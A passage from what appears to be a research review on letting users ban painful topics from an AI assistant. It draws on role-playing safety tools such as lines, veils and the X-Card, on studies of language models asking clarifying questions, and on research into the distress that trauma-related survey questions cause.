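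A veil lets a player limit how a topic is described without banning it. White (2020), in *The Discourse of Player Safety in the Forge Diaspora, 2003-2013*, a history of online arguments about these tools, quotes a player who gets anxious in crowds. The player accepted crowds in the game and only wanted the GM to avoid a detailed description of people pushing against them from every side. A line against crowds would have removed every busy market and battlefield for no benefit.

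Lines and veils specify how completely to exclude a subject, but a line can still be unclear about what it covers. John Stavropoulos's *Safety Tools for Simulations and Role-Playing Games* describes a comedy game in which one player said beforehand that she didn't want any non-consensual sex. She then had her own character attempt a sexual assault. She had meant only that it shouldn't happen to her character, but her words covered the whole game. The other players had no reason to ask what she meant, because her request sounded clear.

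For the user whose mother has died, a line would keep her mother out of the assistant's replies altogether. The assistant wouldn't suggest phoning her or mention "your mother's recipe". Taken literally, the line would also prevent it from referring to her when the user asked about probate, because a line binds everyone at the table, including the person who drew it. Under a veil, the assistant could take the death into account without describing it. It could keep the anniversary free, give directions to the hospital without saying who died there, and talk about "the estate" when she asked about probate. A veil therefore permits silent use, which none of the menus in earlier sections offers. But neither term settles whether the Mother's Day reminder, the novel about grief or the friend's mother counts as part of the subject.

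### The *Consent in Gaming* checklist

*Consent in Gaming*, a free guide by Reynolds and Germain that Monte Cook Games published in 2019, includes a form for recording these limits. The form has space for the game's planned theme and rating, followed by a list of subjects that each player marks red, yellow or green. According to the review site Gnome Stew, red means the player doesn't want the subject in the game, and yellow means they don't want it in much detail. Green means the subject is fine. Red is thus close to a line, and yellow to a veil.

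The subjects on the form range from spiders and tornadoes to sex and self-harm, and players can add their own, as d20 Radio's *Etiquette & Protocol* explains. Groups can go through the form at "session zero", a planning meeting before the first game, along with ordinary questions such as which genres they like. Reynolds and Germain don't require anyone to explain their marks. If a player objects to something during a game, talking about it afterwards may help the group update its limits, but Reynolds and Germain advise the others to respect how much that player is willing to discuss.

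d20 Radio defends the form as a way to make expressing dislikes and triggers easy and free of stress. Others thought it went too far. A poster in *Consent in Gaming*, a thread about the guide on the games site EN World, complained that it has far too many items, leaves no room for debate and is open to abuse. If a dozen players couldn't cope with thirst in a story, the poster wrote, they would have a much bigger problem. Another poster rejected the guide's default, under which a subject stays out unless everyone agrees to it, because they couldn't anticipate everything that might upset a player. But the same person found a short list of the likeliest subjects very helpful.

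The colours also depend on how each player reads the item. Someone who marks "alcohol" yellow may mind jokes about drunks but not a serious story about addiction, or the other way round. The GM can ask which at session zero, but a company that copied only the form would lose the chance to ask.

### How the X-Card works

Stavropoulos invented the X-Card for conventions, where strangers may play together for a few hours. He told White that people who attended his events had reported a problem with power. Even when players voiced a concern, the GM decided how seriously to take it, and some GMs ignored it. The card gives that decision to the player. It works as follows:

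1. Before the game, the person running it draws an X on an index card, puts the card in the middle of the table and explains it. They ask whether everyone agrees to use it or would prefer another tool.
2. Anyone who becomes uncomfortable, including the GM, lifts or taps the card.
3. The group edits out whatever prompted this and carries on.
4. The player owes no explanation. In the words of the script, "You don't have to explain why. It doesn't matter why."
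5. Anyone can call for a break and a private talk if removing the content isn't enough.

When the others can't tell what the player objected to, Stavropoulos recommends calling a break, during which the person running the game or a close friend speaks to the player privately. The player may explain, but nobody should press them.

A few words are often enough to clarify a ban. In an example from EN World's *X & O For More Fun*, a player tapped the card and said, "no suicide comments". He didn't have to explain why, and the argument between the characters resumed within seconds. For any topic ban, people need to understand what to leave out, but they can usually honour the limit without knowing the reason for it.

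Stavropoulos also encourages people to use the card for small things. Players have used it when comic elves turned up in a realistic horror game, and when he described a character's smoking to someone who was trying to quit. He thinks frequent use makes people more likely to use the card when they badly need it. It also protects their privacy, because if players tapped the card only for trauma, each tap would reveal that the player had a trauma.

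He now also suggests letting players say that a scene is making them nervous without stopping it, or replace its content with something else. He advises people who have trouble remembering what others have ruled out to write it down privately, and to apologise quickly if they slip.

### Objections to the card

Many critics think the card makes a game worse for everyone else. White quotes one who feared it would take uncomfortable decisions out of the game, and another who accused its users of wanting the world to cater to them. Stavropoulos says a prominent member of an online design community tore up an X-Card in front of him. Other critics thought adults should simply talk to the group about what bothered them. White observes that most people in these arguments assumed a stable group of friends, whereas Stavropoulos had designed the card for strangers. Similarly, a poster in the forum thread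 *Did anyone here use the X-card system?* (2023) finds the card very useful at a convention but far less necessary among four old friends who have already had a session zero.

Another worry is that the card could make games less safe. In 2013, the designer Vincent Baker argued that it has "a subtly provocative effect". If players know that anybody can stop a scene, they may feel free to push it further. Stavropoulos replied that he had seen many positive examples and only theoretical negative ones. In his guide, he concedes that players may go further than they otherwise would, but says this rarely happens. Baker has since told White that he has completely reversed his position on whether well-designed games need such tools, and now considers them valuable and important.

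Another designer, Meguey Baker, thinks removing a scene without discussion is too much like what happens in abusive homes, where, she told White, children may learn that they must act as though nothing happened and move on. She recommends Script Change, a tool that lets players pause or fast-forward a scene as well as rewind it. Stavropoulos accepts that the X-Card could itself upset people who have been manipulated into doubting their own memories. Idiomdrottning, who writes about role-playing, adds that other players feel an unsafe lack of control without such tools, so no choice of tool will suit everyone.

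This objection would apply to an assistant too. If it made a remark about a user's mother and then silently deleted it, the user might wonder whether she had imagined it. A short acknowledgement, such as "Sorry, I'll leave that out," would avoid this without asking her for anything.

### Agreeing in advance or stopping in the moment

A checklist can prevent a painful scene, but only if the player expects the subject to come up and is willing to name it. A player can use the X-Card without anticipating the subject, but by the time they tap it they have already heard something upsetting. Stavropoulos once described and acted out turbulence on a plane, which began to affect a player with a past trauma. He stopped as soon as he could, but removing the turbulence was no longer enough, and the group had to abandon the game.

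People have trouble predicting what will upset them because it may not be the obvious subject. Stavropoulos was in a terrible car accident, but certain kinds of snowstorm trigger his trauma, while cars and accidents do not. He could now write "snowstorms" on a form, but he might not have thought of it before the first storm.

Planning can also exclude too much (over-blocking). White quotes a poster from 2010 who liked the idea of lines but not long discussions of them before a game. The poster argued that nobody really knows where their lines are until someone crosses one, so these discussions produce "trenches", in which the group gives up whole areas of acceptable material to stay well clear of a line. The poster would rather have players watch each other for signs of discomfort, apologise and change direction. This avoids trenches, but players can respond only after someone is already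 uncomfortable.

Naming an unwanted subject can itself be unpleasant. When Stavropoulos asked one group what they didn't want in their game, somebody suggested something creepy involving clowns and snakes, which set a strange tone before the game began. He has also often seen people who draw a line bring that content into the game themselves, and thinks this is because talking about it makes them think about it. These are one organiser's impressions, and he prefers the X-Card, which he invented.

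Even he doesn't think the card is enough. He also recommends discussing the content beforehand, and says that not tapping the card doesn't mean a player has agreed to everything else. Players have many reasons to keep quiet. In 2006, Ash Kreider was disappointed when a long game ended in violence between the players' characters. When another player asked why Kreider hadn't set a hard line against it, Kreider replied that doing so would have felt like cheating. Kreider now strongly supports safety tools. Albert Spencer, of Portland State University, argues that consent may not cover everything players experience and need, and that GMs should also keep asking and responding during play.

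The two approaches work best together, since a short list can prevent the most likely harm and a stop signal can deal with the rest. A user who had ruled out her mother as a topic in advance could stop the assistant when it mentioned the hospital, even if she had not thought to list the hospital. But a stop signal alone would protect her poorly from the suggestion to phone her mother, because reading it would already have hurt her.

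### How strong the evidence is

There is little research on whether these tools work. White concludes that the most convincing evidence so far seems to be testimony from people who have played with them. Stavropoulos says he has seen people use the X-Card hundreds of times, in several countries, but he kept no count of the times someone wanted to use it and didn't. A poster in the 2024 forum thread *Safety Tool advice in RPG books ineffective?* knew of no good study comparing the tools. A forum post is weak evidence that no such study exists, but none of the studies covered here makes that comparison.

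Hilman and colleagues come closest to asking players about the subject. They chose nine students at random from 33 who had answered a screening survey at an American college, and interviewed each for 90 minutes about their experience of role-playing games. Eight talked about keeping a safe community at the table, which included making safety agreements before play. This shows that these players valued such agreements, but the researchers didn't set out to measure whether the agreements prevented any distress. All nine were between 18 and 22 and eight identified as queer, so other players may feel differently.

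One study, Hirt and Lee's *Adventurers and Algorithms*, analysed 326 comments from five Reddit discussions about using AI in these games. Hirt and Lee say that common safety frameworks don't consider AI tools. They give the hypothetical example of a language model generating a scene with triggering themes, which would compromise players' safety and reduce the GM's trust in the model. Commenters who discussed safety were mainly concerned with whether the GM had told players about using AI at all. Hirt and Lee recommend adding AI to consent surveys, but they didn't test whether a model can keep to a line or a veil.

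### What an assistant could borrow

The easiest thing to copy is the pair of clear levels, "it never comes up" and "it can matter, but don't describe it". These are more useful than the photo apps' "less" and "never" because they distinguish mentioning a fact from acting on it. Most users wouldn't know what "line" and "veil" mean, so each level would need a sentence of explanation, as in Google Photos.

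A stop signal would also transfer well to an assistant. Each reply could have a button that removes an unwelcome remark and keeps the subject out of later replies, without a menu or a request for reasons. The difficulty is working out what the user objected to. At a table, a tap usually refers to whatever was just said, but an assistant's reply may be ten paragraphs long. The user could tap the particular sentence without having to type anything. If the subject is still unclear, the assistant could drop everything personal in that reply for the time being and later ask what to leave out, without ever asking why, which would be the nearest equivalent of the private talk during a break.

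An assistant could accept a broad ban more readily than a group of players can. When the most sensitive player sets the line, the others lose material they might have enjoyed, which explains much of the hostility to these tools. A user's ban on her own assistant takes nothing away from anyone else, so there is no reason to make her defend it. If it is too wide, she is the one who misses out, and she can narrow it later.

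Meguey Baker calls noticing that a friend at the table is uncomfortable "the original safety tool", and a good GM may change direction before anybody touches the X-Card. A chat assistant gets no such warning because it can't see the user's face, and it shouldn't treat an unused stop button as evidence that she didn't mind.

A convention game also ends within hours, so a limit that is too wide can't spoil much, and players can set it quickly and forget about it. A topic ban that a user sets for an assistant may last for years, and it has to apply to tasks that nobody had in mind at the time. The stop signal should still carry over to later chats by default, because otherwise the user would have to be upset again in each one before she could use it. But she should be able to reopen the subject as easily as she closed it, just as players can change their minds between sessions.

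## Experiments in which a model questions the user about a rule

Researchers have tested whether a language model can ask a person about a rule, as a game master can ask a player what a limit covers, and then predict how that person would apply it to new cases. The models did fairly well, but the rules were about things like email addresses and healthy food, not banned topics.

### Generative active task elicitation

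Someone who says she likes articles about tennis might mean news about professional tournaments or advice on her own serve. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* to show how much a short description leaves out. They propose that the model look for such gaps and ask the user about them, a procedure they call generative active task elicitation (GATE).

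In GATE's first stage, GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the conversation so far, then writes the question it predicts will reveal the most. It repeats this after each answer until time runs out. In the second stage, GPT-4 reads the whole conversation along with a new case and estimates how likely the user is to say yes to it. GATE does not retrain the model, so the conversation itself serves as the rule. An assistant that stored a topic ban this way would load several questions and answers about the user's mother into every chat, which could worsen the pink-elephant effect.

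The researchers tried three kinds of question:

- Open questions, such as which hobbies the user enjoys and why.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
- Borderline cases, or "edge cases", which the model makes up for the user to judge. One was an imaginary article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine".

Participants could answer the model's questions in as much detail as they liked. When the model asked about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed a family, one participant saw no problem with it. The participant also settled a case the model hadn't asked about, by adding that stealing to get back at the corporation would be wrong.

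The experiment covered three subjects: which online articles people would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. The 388 participants came mostly from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. Each participant used one method for one subject for up to five minutes, then judged a set of new cases. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and GPT-4 based its predictions on that paragraph. For the articles only, two more groups labelled existing news stories instead.

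Li and colleagues describe the aim as minimising α·C + β·A, where C is the burden on the user of specifying the rule, A is how far the model's predictions differ from the user's own decisions, and α and β weight the two. Every participant had five minutes, so the researchers could hold C roughly constant and compare accuracy. For a topic ban, C would have to include upset as well as time.

The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that the model gave to the participant's actual answer. If the model put the chance of a yes at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers recalculated the score after each minute of conversation and measured the area under the curve, so a method that learned most in the first minute did better than one that caught up at the end. This measure suits topic bans because a grieving user may well stop after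 one question.

All three kinds of question led to better predictions than having no information about the user, although for email addresses only the borderline cases did so by a statistically significant margin. Li and colleagues also report that GATE beat the participants' own paragraphs in six out of ten comparisons by the final score, and in seven out of ten by the area under the curve. Yes-or-no questions were the most consistent, beating the paragraphs for all three subjects, though there were too few participants to be sure of the difference for the stolen bread. On a seven-point scale, participants generally rated the model's questions as no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and yes-or-no questions and examples were among the easiest.

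The paragraphs did badly partly because people don't know what they have left out. Participants who wrote about articles gave their paragraphs an average of 5.3 out of 7 for covering their preferences, but only 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For the stolen bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. GPT-4 did slightly worse on email addresses with people's paragraphs than without them, though this may have been chance.

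A user who types "Don't bring up my mother" gives the model far less information than a paragraph written over five minutes would, so questions might help her more than they helped these participants. But few people would spend five minutes answering questions just to set a ban.

### Labels, rules and prompts

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Leijie Wang and colleagues compared three tools that let ordinary people build a filter. The 37 participants were students with no programming experience, who imagined that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos about gun control had drawn many comments. Each participant first marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove", which would later be used to test their filters. They then had 15 minutes with each tool, in random order.

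With the first tool, participants labelled comments to train a simple machine-learning program, which selected the comments with the least certain predictions for them to label next. With the second, they wrote keyword rules, and the tool suggested synonyms and spelling variants. With the third, they wrote a prompt describing unwanted comments, and GPT-4 applied it.

The researchers measured precision (P), the share of removed comments that the participant wanted removed, and recall (R), the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught. Over-blocking lowers precision, and under-blocking lowers recall. F1 combines the two measures as 2PR / (P + R). The table shows the differences after 15 minutes, with an asterisk on the statistically significant ones.

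| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labels | +0.074 | +0.205* | +0.141* |
| Prompts minus rules | −0.023 | +0.232* | +0.105* |
| Rules minus labels | +0.097* | −0.027 | +0.036 |

Prompts caught over 20 percentage points more of the unwanted comments than either alternative, and were about as precise as rules. They reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average, but participants struggled to improve them after that. Participants tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment instead of narrowing the ones they had, because narrowing took more thought, and precision stopped rising. One participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt and GPT-4 still let it through. Another found that the filter had removed "Jessica is the best" and couldn't work out why.

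Prompts did best here but worse than questions in GATE. These results don't conflict, because none of the three tools compared here asked questions in words. The labels may have done poorly because a much simpler program than GPT-4 processed them. In GATE, GPT-4 interpreted people's judgements of borderline cases.

The tools also differed in how much unpleasant material people had to read. Participants reviewed an average of 133 comments when labelling, 127 when writing rules and 53 when writing prompts. They found labelling the least frustrating and demanding of the three even though it involved reading the most comments, presumably because each decision was easy.

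Participants had no clear favourite overall. One would use rules only for "a particular topic that was very distressing", such as a bombing that had affected them personally, because a short list of words would be enough. A short list probably covers a bombing better than it covers a topic such as someone's mother. Participants also disagreed about which error was worse. One thought letting unwanted comments through was far worse than losing a harmless one, while another worried about ending up in an echo chamber.

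### Borderline cases that sharpen a definition

A year later, *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) addressed the refinement that participants had found hard. Its system helps a user define a vague category of pictures, such as "healthy food". It first suggests narrower categories, such as fresh fruit or fried fast food, and the user decides which belong. It then shows her small batches of borderline pictures that raise the same difficulty, such as healthy dishes in creamy sauces. She marks each as in or out and can say why in a few casual words. A language model drafts several revised definitions, and the system keeps the one that best fits all her decisions so far.

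The researchers tested the new system on nine people at Google who had never worked as content moderators. Each participant used it in one 90-minute session, and in another searched for borderline pictures and rewrote the definition themselves. The categories were healthy food and a kind of clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. The table compares a filter using the original short description with one using the definition participants reached with the system.

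| Category | Definition | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | Short description | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Clickbait | After borderline pictures | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Healthy food | Short description | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Healthy food | After borderline pictures | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

Precision, which had stalled in the YouTube study, rose for both categories. This suggests that people can refine a rule if a system finds the difficult cases and does the rewriting. But recall fell. If these had been topic bans, the assistant would have wrongly withheld less but let through more of the unwanted mentions, 37% instead of 20% for one subject and 16% instead of 1% for the other. A bereaved user would probably accept more wrongly withheld material in exchange for fewer unwanted mentions. Recall may have fallen partly because the system chooses between definitions by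 F1, which weights precision and recall equally. For a painful subject, a designer could choose a measure that gives more weight to recall.

Participants rated the effort of getting good results at 3.11 with the system and 4.67 without it. They also felt less insecure, stressed or annoyed with the system, rating this 1.67 compared with 3.00 without it. Without the system, they tried 7.3 searches on average and often kept to one kind of difficulty. One said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions." A user setting a ban may also be unsure where its borderline is. However, these averages come from only four or five people using the system for each category.

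*Co-DETECT* (2025) describes a similar tool for text. The tool looks for passages that written instructions leave ambiguous, groups similar ones and suggests a rule for each group, which the user can accept or edit. For a topic ban, one rule about places connected with a person could cover the hospital, the church and the house, so the user wouldn't have to read an example about each.

### Choosing questions by what the answer changes

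GATE's instructions told GPT-4 to ask informative questions, but nothing checked whether the answers would make a difference. Several projects from 2026 try to work this out. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of asking a question a after a conversation h as:

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

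Here o is the user's answer, y is what the assistant produces, and U is how useful y is to her. The first part is the best result the assistant can expect once it has an answer, averaged over the answers she might give. The second part is the best result it can expect without asking.

If a user says "Don't bring up my mother", an assistant that knows the mother has died can be almost certain that the user doesn't want a suggestion to phone her. Asking about this is almost useless because the answer would hardly ever change what the assistant does. Asking about the recipe is more useful, because the assistant may have no idea whether the ban covers it. The assistant can therefore usually leave the cruellest of the eight cases out of its questions.

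The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to ask useful questions about pictures. They removed some details from detailed descriptions of photographs and had the model question a simulated user, another language model that could see the full description. They rewarded the model based on how many missing details its final description included. With the same number of questions, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the missing details, compared with 27.7% before training. Training made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask anything, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than just guessing better.

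They then tested it on 76 people in 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a picture like it and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the reference description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |

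With the trained model, people answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got closer to the photograph. But each question and answer was longer, and fewer of the questions were yes-or-no. In GATE, yes-or-no questions had looked like the safest choice because they were easy to answer and consistently useful. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that a few well-chosen, longer questions can work better than several short ones, although they didn't compare the two forms directly. They also caution against equating fewer answers with a lower mental load. Someone who would rather not write about her mother at all could easily find three long answers worse than five taps on "yes" or "no".

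In this study, the participants decided when to stop. When the trained models decided for themselves with simulated users, they tended to stop early and recovered 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points less on average. Stopping early is a fault if the goal is to copy a photograph, but a user who has just banned a painful subject may prefer an assistant that stops too soon.

Other researchers have trained models to ask only when it helps. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) summarises work by Zhang and colleagues, who simulated the conversation that would follow each possible question, scored each question by the accuracy of the final answer and trained a model to prefer the highest-scoring questions. Models may need such training. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Su and Cardie showing that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked about it but otherwise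 simply answer it.

Tang and colleagues treat two clarifications as equivalent if they lead to the same answer. In their example, a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. "The 1967 film" and "Disney's 1967 film" both lead to Sterling Holloway, so asking which the user means is pointless. The 2016 film leads to Scarlett Johansson, so the year matters. By the same reasoning, an assistant needn't ask whether a ban covers the mother's illness or her funeral if it would mention neither.

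Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, turn this idea into a test for programs that write code. Their method works as follows:

1. The model lists possible questions about a programming request, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second, then runs all six on the same inputs.
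4. It keeps the question only if the two groups produce different results on at least one input. At least two of the three programs in each group must agree, so that one faulty program can't decide the matter.
5. It asks the surviving questions one at a time and drops any that earlier answers have made unnecessary.

In tests with four models, CONTRA averaged an F1 of 41.20% on a benchmark that lists the questions each request needs, against 27.32% for the best of three other methods. This is a clear improvement but still far from reliable, since fewer than half of CONTRA's questions were on the list and it missed about 62% of the listed questions. In a test with GPT-5-mini, leaving out steps 3 and 4 cut precision from 36.20% to 28.04% but raised recall from 34.56% to 38.88%, so those steps also removed some good questions.

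An assistant could use the same approach on a topic ban. It could draft replies to a few likely requests, such as directions to a pharmacy or ideas for dinner, under both a narrow and a wide reading of the ban, and ask the user only about differences that matter. She wouldn't see the drafts or the rejected questions, so the assistant could consider the hospital and the phone call without mentioning either to her. Replies would be harder to compare than programs because they can differ in wording without differing in anything she cares about. A second model would probably have to check whether each draft mentioned her mother or came close to doing so.

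### Five questions about "my mother"

Suppose a user says "Don't bring up my mother" and the assistant responds with one open question, one yes-or-no question and three borderline cases. The table lists possible answers from the user and which of the eight cases each answer would settle.

| Question | Her answer | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Open: "What should I leave out, and what should I still help with?" | "Just don't mention her. I still need help with the estate." | No suggestion to phone her. Her own questions about probate are fine. |
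| Yes-or-no: "Should I avoid related subjects too?" | "No" | The Mother's Day reminder, the recipe, the novel, the friend's mother and the hospital are fine if her own mother isn't mentioned. |
| The same question | "Yes" | No Mother's Day reminder, recipe or hospital. The novel and the friend's mother are still unclear. |
| Borderline case: "Could I suggest a dish she taught you, without saying so?" | "Yes" | The recipe is fine without the credit. |
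| Borderline case: "If a friend writes about her own mother, can I include that in a summary?" | "Yes" | The friend's mother is fine. |
| Borderline case: "Can I keep certain dates free without saying why?" | "Yes" | The anniversary stays free. |

If she answers "No" to the yes-or-no question, the assistant can skip asking about the recipe and the friend's mother, just as CONTRA drops questions that earlier answers have settled. The open question, the yes-or-no question and the question about dates then settle all eight cases without mentioning her mother.

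If she answers "Yes", the assistant learns less, because it is unclear what counts as "related". A novel about somebody else's grief might count, and so might the estate, which she has just asked for help with. Her answer to the recipe question is useful because it contradicts that "Yes". Like the participant who ruled out everything but .com and co.uk, she has stated a broader rule than she holds. The assistant should then doubt whether she meant to exclude the hospital either, and could check with one more question. It can wait to ask about novels until one comes up.

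Neutral wording avoids most of the pain these questions could cause. "Related subjects" and "certain dates" refer to the hospital and the anniversary without naming them, and the same words would work for a divorce or a miscarriage. It would be better to offer her two boxes, "Only discuss this when I raise it" and "Avoid related subjects too", than to ask the shorter question "Only when you raise it, or also related subjects?" That question combines who may raise the subject with how broad it is, and she might want to talk about her mother when she chooses and still avoid related subjects the rest of the time. With the boxes, she could tick either, both or neither, and wouldn't have to write anything.

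But neutral words are less exact. She might agree to keep "certain dates" free without realising which dates the assistant means, or she and the model might have different ideas of what is related. People in the GATE experiment overrated how well their own general descriptions covered their preferences, and users could easily overrate a general answer in the same way. The assistant could put a "Show an example" link beside each box, so she would read about the recipe or the hospital only if she chose to.

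### Mental effort and distress

None of these studies asked people about a painful subject in their own lives. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* came closest, because its comments included profanity and hate speech, which the researchers had warned participants about. But the participants were role-playing a YouTuber, and the topic was gun control rather than a private loss, though it may have been close to one for some of them.

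The effort ratings are weak evidence of how a bereaved user would feel, because Li and colleagues asked how mentally demanding the conversation was, and a question can be easy to answer and still hurt. "Can I mention the hospital where your mother died?" takes almost no thought. They also told participants that they could skip questions that were "overly broad or uncomfortable", but don't report how many did. The stress ratings in Wang and colleagues' study are more relevant, but they compare two ways of sorting pictures of food and clickbait. The borderline pictures probably reduced stress by saving people a tedious search. A borderline case about a dead parent would save the same effort, but reading it could upset the user.

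Developers shouldn't trust simulated users to show how bereaved people would feel about being questioned, since simulations don't reliably reproduce people's views even on less personal subjects. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play their participants, using short descriptions of imaginary people, the results broadly matched those from real participants for articles and email addresses, but not for the ethics of stealing bread. Pranav M R and colleagues trained one version of their model on simulated users who lost patience, and it did no better with impatient simulated users than the version trained on patient ones.

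## What it costs a distressed person to be asked

Psychologists have had to study whether painful questions hurt people, because an ethics committee can stop a study that asks such questions. In *How Concerned Are Institutional Review Boards About Trauma-Related Research?*, Jaffe, Hein and DiLillo surveyed 123 trauma researchers. A committee had raised concerns about such questions with 74 of them and had refused to approve a study by 17. The research prompted by this dispute is the nearest thing to evidence on how much a question about the scope of a topic ban might hurt a grieving user, although it wasn't designed for that purpose.

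### How participants react

The main summary of this research is *Does it hurt to ask?* (Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled 70 samples with 73,959 adult participants in total. Questions about trauma caused some immediate distress, but it was not extreme. People who had been through trauma or had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) felt more distress, particularly in interviews, but even they generally found taking part positive and did not regret it. In *Study* (2015), a University of Nebraska-Lincoln news article about the research, Jaffe describes the stress as low to moderate and the benefit as moderate to high.

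Later work mostly agrees. *Talking about trauma* (2025), a review of 17 studies with 40,660 young people, also found that they reported more benefits than costs, and that costs were higher for those with a trauma history or symptoms. Mathews, MacMillan and colleagues (2022), in *The ethics of child maltreatment surveys in relation to participant distress*, collected figures from individual surveys about abuse and violence:

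| Survey | Participants | Upset or distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 3,118 adults | 2.9% |
| Canada | 1,000 adults | 4.0% |
| United States | 2,312 people aged 10 to 17 | 4.6% |
| United Kingdom | 2,275 people aged 11 to 17 | 7.9% |
| South Africa | 3,264 people aged 12 to 15 | 12.3% |

Few people regretted taking part in most of these surveys, though in South Africa 14% said they would not take part again. In the American survey, only seven participants were both upset and unwilling to repeat it. Six gave its length as the reason, and one objected to the nature of the questions.

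The percentages depend heavily on what researchers count. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites a meta-analysis in which about 25% of adults reported a distressing effect, with an interquartile range of 4.3% to 50%. That analysis counted unwanted thoughts and unexpected upset as well as distress, which probably helps explain why its figure is higher than most in the table.

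*Collecting mortality data via mobile phone surveys* reports a trial in Malawi that randomly assigned mobile phone users a questionnaire about either deaths among their relatives or economic matters. Of those who finished, 40 of 1,174 (3.4%) said the questions about deaths had upset them, compared with 11 of 378 (2.9%) for the economic questions. This is reassuring, because it shows that a few people find almost any survey upsetting. But 12 of the 40 were "very upset", and people who had recently lost a relative said this more often than others. A user who sets a topic ban in the week of her mother's funeral is more like these recently bereaved participants than the average one.

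The other study, *The Reactions of Adolescents, Parents and Clinicians to Participating in Qualitative Research*, used interviews with all three groups about young people bereaved by suicide or another traumatic death. Most participants reported no distress and said they would recommend taking part, but the adolescents reported more distress than the adults.

Some people can react very badly even when average distress is low. In *Carers' Motivations for, and Experiences of, Participating in Suicide Research*, a 30-year-old respondent whose sibling had been suicidal wrote that the survey was "Almost like I was reliving the event again."

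How researchers ask also matters a lot. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* describes a study of 100 women with PTSD who were seeking therapy after violence. Only 8% found the questionnaires distressing, compared with 19% for the clinical interview and 53% for talking about the trauma itself. Although the assessment took three days, 95% were willing to do something similar again. If the pattern holds for assistants, a user should find two boxes to tick much less distressing than an invitation to explain what happened.

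### Distress and unwanted thoughts

Most of these studies measured whether people felt upset. A topic ban is meant to do something slightly different, to spare the user from having to think about a subject, and one experiment suggests that questions can make her think about it even when they don't upset her.

Paing, O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Does Answering Survey Questions About Mental Health Cause Distress?*, randomly gave 871 people in Australia and New Zealand either 40 questions about symptoms of trauma, such as flashbacks, or 40 about their personality. Afterwards, the two groups were almost equally stressed, at 38.1 and 37.3 out of 100. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, and the researchers had decided in advance that anything below 0.2 would be too small to matter.

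The groups differed much more on whether the study had made them "think about things I didn't want to think about". On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had answered the trauma questions averaged 2.75 and the others 1.94, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. Paing and colleagues call this the only substantial effect in the study.

A designer of topic bans should care about the unwanted thoughts at least as much as the stress, because the user asked for the ban to avoid those thoughts, though an ethics committee could reasonably give more weight to the stress result. The average answer was below the middle of the scale, so the effect wasn't dramatic. But these participants came from the general population, had few symptoms, and answered questions about symptoms rather than events. A user whose mother recently died might react more strongly to a question about her.

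### Why an assistant's question is different

The people in these studies had agreed to take part, whereas a user who has just said "Don't bring up my mother" has asked not to discuss a subject. The studies therefore probably leave out many of the people most like her.

*The participant's voice* gives some idea of how many people refuse when they can. At the end of a survey about consent, the researchers described one question about trauma and asked for separate permission to show it. Of 268 American crowdworkers, 33 declined, as did 15 of 265 Australian students. Suppose 4% of the crowdworkers who agreed found the question upsetting, as in the Canadian survey, and all 33 who declined would have too. The rate among everyone who made a choice would then be about 16%, four times as high. This is a worst case, because some people presumably declined out of boredom or for privacy.

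Jaffe suggests that participants may also value helping other survivors, and that disclosing a trauma can itself be helpful. An assistant's question about the scope of a ban offers neither benefit. It gives the user a more accurate ban, but she may not have known that hers was inaccurate.

People who talk about trauma outside research have more mixed experiences. Crockford, Hawthorne and Leeuwerik (2025), in *How do transgender young people experience talking about trauma with services?*, interviewed six young people. Some found these conversations supportive and even transformative, while others found them deeply distressing and reminiscent of the trauma. In *The feasibility and acceptability of delivering a group trauma‐focused intervention*, a study of therapy for children in care, a carer recalled that a boy who didn't want to attend had said, "I've learnt how to push it all down ..."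 Both studies are small and concern much longer conversations than an assistant would need, but someone setting a topic ban might give a reason close to the boy's.

The assistant's question is easier to answer than the researchers' questions. Researchers ask whether someone was assaulted, how often and by whom, whereas an assistant can ask "Should I avoid related subjects too?", which doesn't require the user to describe anything. The assistant also needs to ask only once or twice, while the women with PTSD went through three or four hours of assessment a day. But users who set a topic ban are likely to be more reluctant than research participants, and nobody has measured whether that matters more than the question being much milder. The research therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit for the distress the assistant's question might cause.

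The evidence has gaps even within research. Mathews and colleagues point out that studies have rarely been able to show whether their questions caused the distress or how participants felt in the long term, and that participants may hide distress to make a good impression.

### Choice and control

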